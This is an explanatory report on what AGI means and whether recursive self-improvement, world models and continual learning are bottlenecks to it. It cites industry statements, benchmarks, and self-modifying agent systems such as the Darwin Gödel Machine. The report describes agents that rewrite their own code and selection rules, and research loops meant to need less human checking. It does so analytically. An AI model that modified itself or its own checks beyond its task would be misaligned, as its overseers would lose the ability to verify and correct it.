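# Recursive self-improvement and world models as bottlenecks on the road to AGI

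## What do AGI, recursive self-improvement and world models mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a system built for one job, such as playing chess. Several of the largest AI companies have made it their goal. People often name two things that still separate today's systems from AGI. One is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The other is a world model, a learned predictor of how a situation will change, especially in response to an action.

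A world model is an ability that a system has or lacks, perhaps to a degree. Recursive self-improvement is a way of making systems, and it might give them whatever abilities they lack, including world models. Both terms, like AGI, have loose and strict uses, and part of the disagreement about when AGI will come is about what would count as AGI.

### Three standards for AGI

Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them, which the term AGI now tends to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers only generality and concludes that AGI arrived with those early models, years ago. Most people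 apply a stricter standard, though they disagree on what it should be.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work directly inside a computer's software. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable ...". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that this definition contains a value judgement, because which work counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales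 was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

Walsh's objection works against only some definitions of AGI. A system could fail at a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most paid work, so it could still meet the charter's standard. But Brockman reportedly based his case on Astra's skill at operating a computer and its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system adapts to unfamiliar problems, and neither measures most paid work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result meaningful progress and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The term has lost some standing even inside OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before Brockman's announcement, while allowing that AGI was "sort of" here.

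Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do" (StationLM's transcript of *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*). Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence would go beyond that. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, an article in The Decoder, describes the test Legg proposes for minimal AGI. The system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system must then spend months looking for a weak point and find none. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report Legg co-wrote,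 defines AGI more technically as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them, because current models are.

Legg has not accepted Brockman's announcement. He called it premature to declare AGI achieved, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

Demis Hassabis, Legg's fellow co-founder, uses "AGI" without a qualifier to mean the full range of human cognitive abilities. In remarks quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he asks for consistent performance across all cognitive tasks and the ability to invent hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. A program that plays Go at the level of a world champion, for example, might not have been able to invent the game. This standard is demanding even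 in 2026. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-constructed proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, but the famous problem it settles was posed by people.

To make the demand concrete, Hassabis has proposed what the press calls the Einstein test, in which a system is trained only on knowledge from before one of Einstein's discoveries to see whether it makes the discovery itself. Reports differ on the cut-off year and the discovery. The Asia Business Daily, in *DeepMind CEO*, quoted Hassabis in February 2026 as choosing a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915, as the target. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives the same dates, and Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces them to an interview in Bangalore on 17 February. But 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*,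 gives a cut-off of 1901 and a target of Einstein's 1905 papers, which include special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. This does not look like a misprint, since each cut-off falls four years before its target. The 1911 version is safer to cite because it is backed by a direct quotation from Hassabis. It is also easier in one respect, because a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 would already have special relativity to build on.

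The cleanest evidence of how much the choice of standard can move the predicted date comes from Legg, who has put three to six years between minimal and full AGI. Comparisons across forecasters show much larger gaps, but they mix differences of definition with differences of opinion. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares an industry report that predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it with an expert panel whose median answer was 2050. The panel's definition requires AGI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs.

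Some researchers have tried to replace the argument over what AGI means with a measurement. *A Definition of AGI* compares models with a well-educated adult, scoring them in ten cognitive domains drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both models are now old, and the more durable finding is that their abilities were uneven, with strong knowledge but very weak storage of long-term memories.

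### How a language model is trained

That weakness is related to how developers train these systems. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to each token that could come next. If the token that actually came next had probability *p*, the model's error, or loss, at that position is −log *p*. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gave the right token a 90 per cent chance, and about 4.6 when it gave it 1 per cent. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or facts of geography, but the model has to learn a good deal of both to predict well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model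 attempts whole tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the kind that matters most for coding and mathematics, in which a program checks each answer and training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct ones.

After this, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model. Salvaggio credits reinforcement learning on checkable answers with much of the recent progress in code and mathematics, but warns that this progress does not mean the models are getting better at everything else they would need to improve themselves. That is logically correct, but how much it matters depends on how much of AI research consists of tasks with checkable answers.

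### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than language models. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio) and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

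The first part of this follows from the definition. The explosion also assumes that each round of improvement does not become so much harder than the last that the process stalls. Good's argument starts from a machine that is already far beyond AGI, and Genewein and colleagues discuss recursive improvement as a route from AGI to superintelligence. Those who call recursive improvement a key to AGI claim instead that the process can start earlier, with systems that are good at AI research but still deficient in other areas.

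Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement," describes a "seed AI" as a starting system that grows by improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such improvement recursive only if it expands the system's capacity to improve, beyond raising its performance at some task. A chess program that adjusts itself after every game gets better at chess but not at adjusting chess programs, so its improvement is not recursive.

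People now use the term RSI for at least three different things.

- **A program that rewrites itself.** The strictest example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may change any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the change is beneficial. Proofs of that sort are far harder to come by for a large neural network than for a small program. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) uses a looser version, in which models modify their own training process, data or architecture.
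- **A model that goes on learning after its release.** Researchers call this continual learning. Today's models mostly lack it, and Hassabis, as reported in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, says they have a "goldfish brain": a model can look something up on the internet, but the knowledge does not change the model and is gone after the session. Lasting memory would be self-improvement of a kind. It would be recursive only if some of what the model learned made it a better learner.
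- **A laboratory whose AI helps build its next AI.** Astra is a modest example. OpenAI said it was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. No model here alters itself. Staff, older models and a great many computers together produce a newer model, which then joins the work on its successor.

In this report, RSI mainly means the laboratory process, which companies can already practise in part. At the low end, models select or write training data for their successors. At the high end, AI carries out the whole research cycle without humans, which people in the field call closing the loop. Genewein and colleagues count the entire range as recursive improvement and expect the greatest acceleration under full automation. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and for this sense of RSI the best answer is the laboratory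 as a whole. So a claim that "AI is improving itself" may describe a company in which people still choose every research direction.

### World models

A world model is an internal representation of things in the world that can be used to predict what will happen to them. For example, someone who sees an elbow about to push a glass towards the edge of a table knows that the glass will slide, tip, fall and probably break, and that none of this will happen if somebody moves it first. They don't need to have studied physics to know this.

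The example involves two abilities, predicting what will happen if no one intervenes and predicting what would happen under different actions (pushing the glass, moving it, leaving it alone). The second makes planning possible, because a system that can compare consequences in advance doesn't have to learn everything by trial and error. World models can also cover things other than physical objects. A programmer who foresees which tests an edit will break is using a world model of the software.

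The term "world model" is also used loosely. The Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* lists world models and continual learning among the things Hassabis considers missing. It places the term somewhere between a philosophical concept and a technical one, and compares world models to the intuitive physics of humans and other mammals. Some engineers use the term for a separate predictor that they build. Others use it for any knowledge of cause and effect a system has picked up, wherever in the system that knowledge is held. In this broader sense, a language model may already have a world model, since predicting the next word well after "the glass slid off the edge and" requires some knowledge of how glasses behave.

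### Two senses of "bottleneck"

A bottleneck on the road to AGI can mean something that AGI requires. It can also mean the slowest step, which determines when AGI arrives. That step doesn't have to be part of the AGI itself. For example, a six-month wait for a building permit can delay a house more than two weeks of work on the roof, even though the permit isn't part of the house.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a way of speeding up AI research rather than a component of AGI, so it has more to do with when AGI arrives than with whether it can be built. Human researchers could in principle find every missing piece themselves, as they found most of the earlier ones, and the finished system would be just as general. RSI would be indispensable only if the remaining problems were beyond people working without AI's help, which nobody has shown. Even when the question is timing, calling RSI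 a bottleneck is shorthand, because the slow step would be the research itself. Automating that research would not necessarily remove the delay. Genewein and colleagues point out that training runs, experiments and new hardware would still take time, computing power, energy and money, so one of those could become the slowest step instead.

The case that AGI needs a world model is much stronger, but how strong depends on the standard for AGI. By Hassabis's standard, AGI needs one almost by definition, because a system that cannot foresee the falling glass lacks part of the human range of abilities. The case is weaker under OpenAI's charter, since a system might outperform people at a great deal of screen-based work with only a patchy grasp of the physical world. If Brockman is right about Astra, whatever world model AGI needs already exists.

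Even if AGI requires world models, they may not be the slowest part to develop. They could be quick to build, or could emerge inside language models without anyone designing them, and in either case they would not delay AGI. World models determine when AGI arrives only if everything else it needs is ready sooner, and automated research might also speed up their development.

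## Why are these two named as keys to AGI?

At a joint session in Davos on 20 January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis what would have changed by their next meeting, which she hoped would be in a year. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said the biggest thing to watch was "AI systems building AI systems". He said the outcome would determine whether AGI was still a few years off or close enough to be an emergency. Hassabis agreed, and added that researchers would have to solve world models and continual learning if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods on its own".

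Hassabis's "if" makes self-improvement the first route and world models the fallback. Self-improvement could lead to AGI in two ways. Automated researchers might push today's methods so far that AGI needs no new ideas, in which case nobody has to solve world models as a separate problem. Or they might find the new ideas themselves, including world models. Human researchers would have to solve world models only if both fail. Hassabis did not say which way he had in mind, and his fifteen-second answer was too brief to give a worked-out theory. The second fits his standard for AGI better, since that standard already requires a world model.

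He also named continual learning alongside world models. People who call self-improvement and world models the two keys leave it out, and it is not obvious that they should.

### The argument for self-improvement

Earlier in the session Amodei had described the mechanism he expects. Models that are good at coding and AI research help produce the next generation, which speeds up work on the one after. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

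1. AI research is mostly digital work, such as writing code, running it and interpreting the results.
2. Much of that work is verifiable, so AI can learn it by trial and error and people can check it cheaply.
3. Gains compound, because a better model does more of the work on its successor.
4. Research can find whatever else AGI turns out to need.
5. So automating AI research is the quickest way to AGI, even if nobody yet knows what is missing.

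People rarely state the fourth step, but the conclusion depends on it. Todd comes close to stating it in *Do we already have AGI?*, suggesting that AI could become able to automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that this could "unlock fully general AI soon after".

Richard Socher, chief executive of the search company You.com, was starting a company to automate research when he summarized the argument as "AI is code, and AI can code" (quoted in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). This is partly right. The program that trains a model is code, but running it takes a great deal of data and hardware, and better code does not increase the supply of chips. Amodei acknowledged this at Davos, naming chip manufacturing and training time as parts of the loop that AI cannot necessarily speed up.

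The claim about verifiability also holds for only some of AI research. Hassabis gave it as a reason why coding and mathematics are easier to automate than the natural sciences, where checking whether a predicted compound works may require an experiment. AI research falls in between. A computer can check in seconds whether code runs, but finding out whether a new training method still helps in a model a hundred times larger may take an expensive training run. So the argument is stronger for the engineering than for deciding what to try.

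Hassabis called the full closing of the loop "an unknown" and said some messier domains may need AGI first. If so, self-improvement cannot be the way to reach AGI in those domains. In May he told Axios that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on recursive self-improvement, but called what they had so far "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make engineers more productive.

### The argument for world models

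The other nomination starts from what an AGI would have to do:

1. An AGI must plan, and by Hassabis's standard it must also control robots and do science.
2. All of these require predicting the effects of actions before taking them.
3. Today's systems predict effects in the physical world poorly.
4. So AGI needs better world models than today's systems have.

The second step is the strongest, since planning depends on prediction. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to build world models, said at Davos that he could not imagine AI agents working without the ability to predict (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Robots need prediction even more, because they cannot break thousands of glasses to learn how to carry them. In science, researchers choose experiments by working out where theories' predictions differ. A good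 enough simulation can also replace some slow experiments.

Hassabis has emphasized this more since Davos. AI科技大本营's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave in Cannes in June, describes him as doubtful that models which improve themselves through code and text alone can reach AGI. He thinks intelligence must understand the physical world, which is why Google DeepMind invests in video models such as Veo and Omni. He linked this to his 2007 research on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and described human imagination as a kind of physical simulator. In January he had been more open to the possibility that self-improvement might be enough. The two positions are compatible if the self-improving laboratory also trains its models on video.

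Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet labelled photo collection, makes a related case for what she calls "spatial intelligence", the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. *A Definition of AGI* associates her company, World Labs, with one skill, remembering where things are. A sample question is whether the refrigerator is to your left or right when you face the kitchen window. Prediction depends on this skill, because a system that has lost track of the refrigerator cannot work out what will happen when its door opens.

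There is evidence for the third step, but it is becoming dated. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) cites IntPhys 2, a Meta test that asks models whether the events in videos are physically plausible. The best models of October 2025 did only slightly better than chance. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 59.7 per cent, which is still below the human average but much closer to it.

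### Memory and continual learning

Hassabis's list of what is missing changes from one occasion to the next. In an earlier interview, quoted in the Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he named reasoning, long-term memory, the invention of hypotheses and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a plan into successively smaller plans. Kahn reports that in a second talk during the same week in Davos, Hassabis listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning, but not world models. In April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

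Some of this is only a difference in wording, since better planning requires better prediction. But some form of memory comes up more regularly than world models, and the most detailed attempt to measure the distance to AGI also points to memory.

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, compares AI with a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with 32 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus. Its ten abilities, worth ten points each, come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, on which psychologists base most modern intelligence tests.

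| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

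The storage tasks are things people do without effort, such as remembering the name of someone they met yesterday or laying out a balance sheet to a standard colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. Neither model scored any points on these tasks, and the paper calls storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck".

World models count for much less in the scoring. The paper connects them with spotting physically impossible events in a video, one of several tasks that share four points. Spatial memory is one of several tasks that share another four. Self-improvement is not among the ten abilities. The paper defines "Recursive AI", which carries out all of AI research without human input, as something separate that could arrive before or after AGI.

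The equal weights are a choice, however, and they may understate the problem with memory. As Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects, a system that cannot retain anything between sessions loses only ten points out of a hundred. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

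*s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores for the separate abilities, and a lower *p* makes weak abilities count for more. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (a point above the published total) to 24 per cent.

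Fourati also simulates a model whose memory storage has improved from 0 to 30 per cent while everything else stays the same. The ordinary average rises by only three points, to 61, but the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. Part of this jump is an artefact, because Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number to stop the calculation collapsing. With one per cent instead, GPT-5 would have started at about 39. The size of the penalty is therefore close to arbitrary, but any small replacement number would pull the score down, so if abilities depend on one another, memory was the first thing to fix in GPT-5.

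GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and the *A Definition of AGI* website lists no scores for later models. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when run inside software that lets it act as an agent, but doubted it would score 100 per cent on every ability. GPT-6 Astra would presumably do better still. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with the many tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and found that nobody had tested it on some of the relevant abilities.

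The best recent evidence on memory comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. In the standard set-up, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. In a second set-up, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compressed long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the first set-up and 99.9 per cent in the second. When it was set to think only briefly, the scores were 17.5 and 98 per cent, so keeping earlier work helped far more than thinking for longer.

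This suggests that good engineering can solve memory within a task, but memory across tasks is a different problem. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that what Astra learns "dies with the run". Henning, in *Continual Learning*, gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A written log would solve that problem, but it would not teach a robot that spills water every week to pour better, because that requires changing the model itself. The two problems often go under one name, and Hendrycks and his co-authors put them in one category, but improving a skill is much harder than remembering a fact. Training a network on a new skill alters parameters that its old skills rely on, so it can forget as it learns. In June Hassabis said that letting models read more text at once would not be enough, and that agents also need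 memory, consolidation and a way to avoid forgetting, according to 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026).

Khoja (one of Hendrycks's co-authors) and Hiscott have ranked the gaps by whether closing them would take ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, or a change as large as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They put world modelling in the easiest group. They rank continual learning as the hardest gap because it is the only one for which they think a breakthrough is necessary, and they expect one on the 2024 scale to be enough.

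Their confidence about world models has little support, though. General progress does tend to lift results on most tests, as they argue, but the best models were barely beating chance on the test they were discussing. People also disagree about how hard continual learning is. Amodei, whom they quote, thinks methods close to today's could achieve it, for instance by training models specifically to learn from the information they are given.

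Self-improvement might also make up for part of this gap. Laboratories already retrain their models every few months, and automated research could shorten that cycle, so that each new model learns from its predecessors' work. Lessons would then accumulate at the laboratory, but this would be less useful to a copy of the model working in a particular office, which needs to learn things its employer may never share with the laboratory.

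### Reliability and new questions

A system can have every ability on the list and still fail too often to work unsupervised. 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Even 80 per cent is low for work that nobody checks. If a project has ten steps and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to about 90 per cent. 虎嗅 also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved leave without thinking and lost $62,000 in four months.

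Reliability is a strange item on a list of missing ingredients because it describes results rather than what produces them. The shop's manager may have failed because it could not foresee the effect of unpaid rent, or because it forgot that the rent was due. A better world model would help in the first case, and better memory in the second. But reliability matters a great deal for self-improvement, where errors can pass from one generation of models to the next and the aim is for people to check less.

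The ability to pose new questions is a more serious rival to these two. At Davos, Hassabis said that coming up with a question or hypothesis was much harder than solving an existing problem, and that there might still be "one or two missing ingredients". By June he was calling the ability to pose questions AI's next hurdle, according to 图灵人工智能. His Einstein test is meant to measure this ability. 程 reports that Hassabis regards high scores on fixed sets of questions as improvement at narrow tasks, which is fair as far as originality is concerned, since someone else chose the questions.

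This ability matters for both nominations, but more for self-improvement. AI that can solve problems but not choose them can automate a good deal of engineering, while people still have to supply the ideas. The argument that research will find whatever is missing then fails at its fourth step, at least for AI working alone, though perhaps not completely. Laboratories have a long list of known problems, such as continual learning, and a system that only answers questions could work through them. AI would need to ask original questions only if the missing ingredient is something nobody has thought to look for.

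There is no agreed way to find out which situation we are in. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers helps little, because no program can score how promising a question is. ARC Prize is only now considering how future tests could measure self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

### Can anyone date AGI without a complete list?

The Forum post about Hassabis is sceptical of his forecast that AGI will arrive within a few years. Hassabis seems unsure that he knows everything that is missing, and the problems he does name are decades old. The post's writer does not see what could justify such confidence, and suggests that people forecast each missing ability separately. The writer guesses that most people would then think AGI is further away.

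If AGI needs five independent breakthroughs, and each has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by some date, the chance of having all five by then is only 33 per cent. But the breakthroughs are unlikely to be independent, because the same computers, money and researchers go into all of them, and a general improvement in models or in automated research would bring several forward together. The chance of having all five would then be between 33 and 80 per cent.

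Khoja and Hiscott had already tried a similar exercise. After going through the gaps one at a time, Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 on the Hendrycks scale by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. So breaking AGI into parts does not always push the forecast date back by decades.

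This answers only part of the objection. Khoja's list is complete by definition, because it covers only the ten categories, and these don't include inventing scientific theories. Khoja's dates are also for AI that matches a well-educated adult, not Einstein. Todd suspects that even a score of 100 would not be AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

A believer in self-improvement can also reply that nobody needs the full list if automated researchers can complete it. That is a legitimate reason to forecast an early date, but the forecast is then only as good as the evidence that AI can do the research.

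An incomplete list of bottlenecks does not necessarily mean that AGI will arrive later, either, because the list may also include problems that will be solved without a special breakthrough. The Forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for generalization. Specialists have misjudged such problems too. Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, its staff expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to work out a new game. About six months after the launch, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels.

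## What would an AI have to do to improve its successors?

AI research consists of many jobs, and an AI could be excellent at some and useless at others. Economists who track automation usually start from O\*NET, a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its tasks for computer researchers are too broad to help much here. One is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho propose a finer list for AI laboratories, with more than sixty tasks sorted into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

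They also rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the work while a person makes the decisions. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person approves the result. Denain and his colleagues admit the ratings are quite subjective. The phases are more useful, because they show where an AI researcher could get stuck.

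### One improvement in six phases

Suppose a laboratory's model is good at German but poor at Zulu. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a small version of this problem as a sample task for AI researchers. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including 1.21 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, and may choose 500 million tokens to train a small model. The score is the model's average loss on good-quality text, with every language counting equally.

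Somebody first has to decide that Zulu deserves computing power and staff time that could go to something else. An AI making this decision needs a sense of what resources each possible project would take and what it might achieve. It is hard to tell whether the AI has chosen well, because the laboratory sees only the results of the project it ran, perhaps months later.

The next job is to *design* an experiment. A random tenth of the pool would include only about 1.2 million tokens of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would raise that to 55.5 million, but the model would train on the entire Zulu pool more than four times and may learn less from each repetition. The researcher could also remove spam and cookie notices, or use less German. A good experiment shows which of these changes matter without using much computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn's sample run begins with equal shares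 and no filtering, as a baseline for later selections. One can judge an AI's designs by giving the AI and a human expert the same budget and seeing who gets the lower loss.

To *build* the experiment, the AI writes the code that picks the documents and feeds them to the training program. Automatic tests are better at catching code that crashes than code that runs but miscounts tokens or lets test documents into the training data. AI can already program for long periods. In MirrorCode, a software engineering test described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a model worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56 per cent of the tasks.

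*Running* the experiment on a single chip takes a few hours and little attention. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster of chips, and Epoch AI divides the work into monitoring runs, maintaining the hardware and serving models to the public reliably. An AI would have to notice when the loss started to climb, find out why and fix the problem. Success is easy to see because the run finishes, the chips stay busy and any outages are short.

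Now suppose the loss on Zulu falls by 2 per cent. To *analyse* this result, the AI has to repeat the run with different random starting values to see whether the gain recurs, and look at the scores for other languages to see whether any got worse. It also has to judge whether the gain would hold in a much larger model, where checking takes much more compute.

Finally, the AI must *communicate* the finding to whoever decides what goes into the next full-scale model. It succeeds if someone else can reproduce the result and can tell from the report how far to trust it. Denain and his colleagues point out that AIs doing research may not need to write memos for one another. They also allow that future systems might make progress in ways nothing like human research, in which case the whole list would need revising.

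Building and running experiments are the quickest phases to check, and deciding what to work on is the slowest, so an AI that learns from checkable results will tend to master building and running first.

### Why today's systems test instead of proving

In all six phases, people learn by trying things and measuring what happens. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would work differently. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings, its own initial code and its goal, which takes the form of a utility *u* to maximize. While it works on its problem, it also searches for proofs. It replaces its current program *p* with a new program *p*′ only once it has proved that

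E[*u* | switch to *p*′ now] > E[*u* | keep running *p*]

E is the expected value. Since *p* includes the search for other replacements, the right-hand side accounts for the chance of finding something better later, so the machine does not adopt the first small improvement it finds. It can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, which makes it fully recursive.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the machine even in principle, because some real improvements may be unprovable and the machine must ignore them. The practical difficulty is much more basic, because without restrictive assumptions nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. For example, a tool for running tests might help a coding agent, but it could also confuse an agent whose model learned to work in a different set-up.

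The Zulu project has the same problem. Proving that a filter will help would require axioms describing the text on the web and how training turns text into abilities, and nobody has them. Without them, an AI that was better at proving theorems would not help much. A trial run, however, gives an approximate answer in a few hours.

Unlike a proof, which covers everything the axioms describe, a test covers only the cases somebody tried. Proof, or something close to it, is still practical for narrow questions, such as whether a redesigned circuit gives the same outputs as the old one. Whether a change makes an AI more capable is a much broader question, and every working system so far relies on experiments to answer it.

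### Rewriting the software around a model

The cheapest thing for an AI to change is the software around its model, meaning the instructions, tools and procedures that turn a text predictor into an agent. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this for a coding agent that starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds, and each round went as follows:

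1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but it never reaches zero.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt 200.
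5. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves finer editing tools, and learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best. These changes also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

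For this process to be recursive, improved agents must help produce further improvements, not just score higher. To test for that, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. This version improved early on, but its gains soon tapered off. In another version, they removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, so a single bad change made later progress harder. The archive mattered because two agents in the line leading to the eventual best agent scored lower than their parents.

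The first comparison is good evidence of recursion on a small scale. It works because the task is so similar to self-modification. An agent that gets better at editing code also gets better at editing its own, whereas getting better at translating Zulu would give it no such advantage. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so it is hard to repeat the experiment enough times to find out how much of the result was luck.

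The process also left some things fixed, including the model and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system as *h* = *A*(*B*, *E*), where *E* is its experience, *h* is what it learns to do, and *B* is its inductive bias, the preferences that determine how it generalizes beyond its experience. An update function *U* revises *B*. Under the paper's definition, full recursive self-improvement requires the system to improve *B* and also revise *U*. The Darwin Gödel Machine could revise only part of its *U*, because people had written the rest and kept it fixed.

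Its most ambitious successor in 2026 is *Hyperagents*, which combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the improvements into one program that can edit all of itself. Of the systems in this family, it comes closest to the recursion of the original Gödel machine, though still without proofs. Others change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rebuilds its own tools in the middle of a job.

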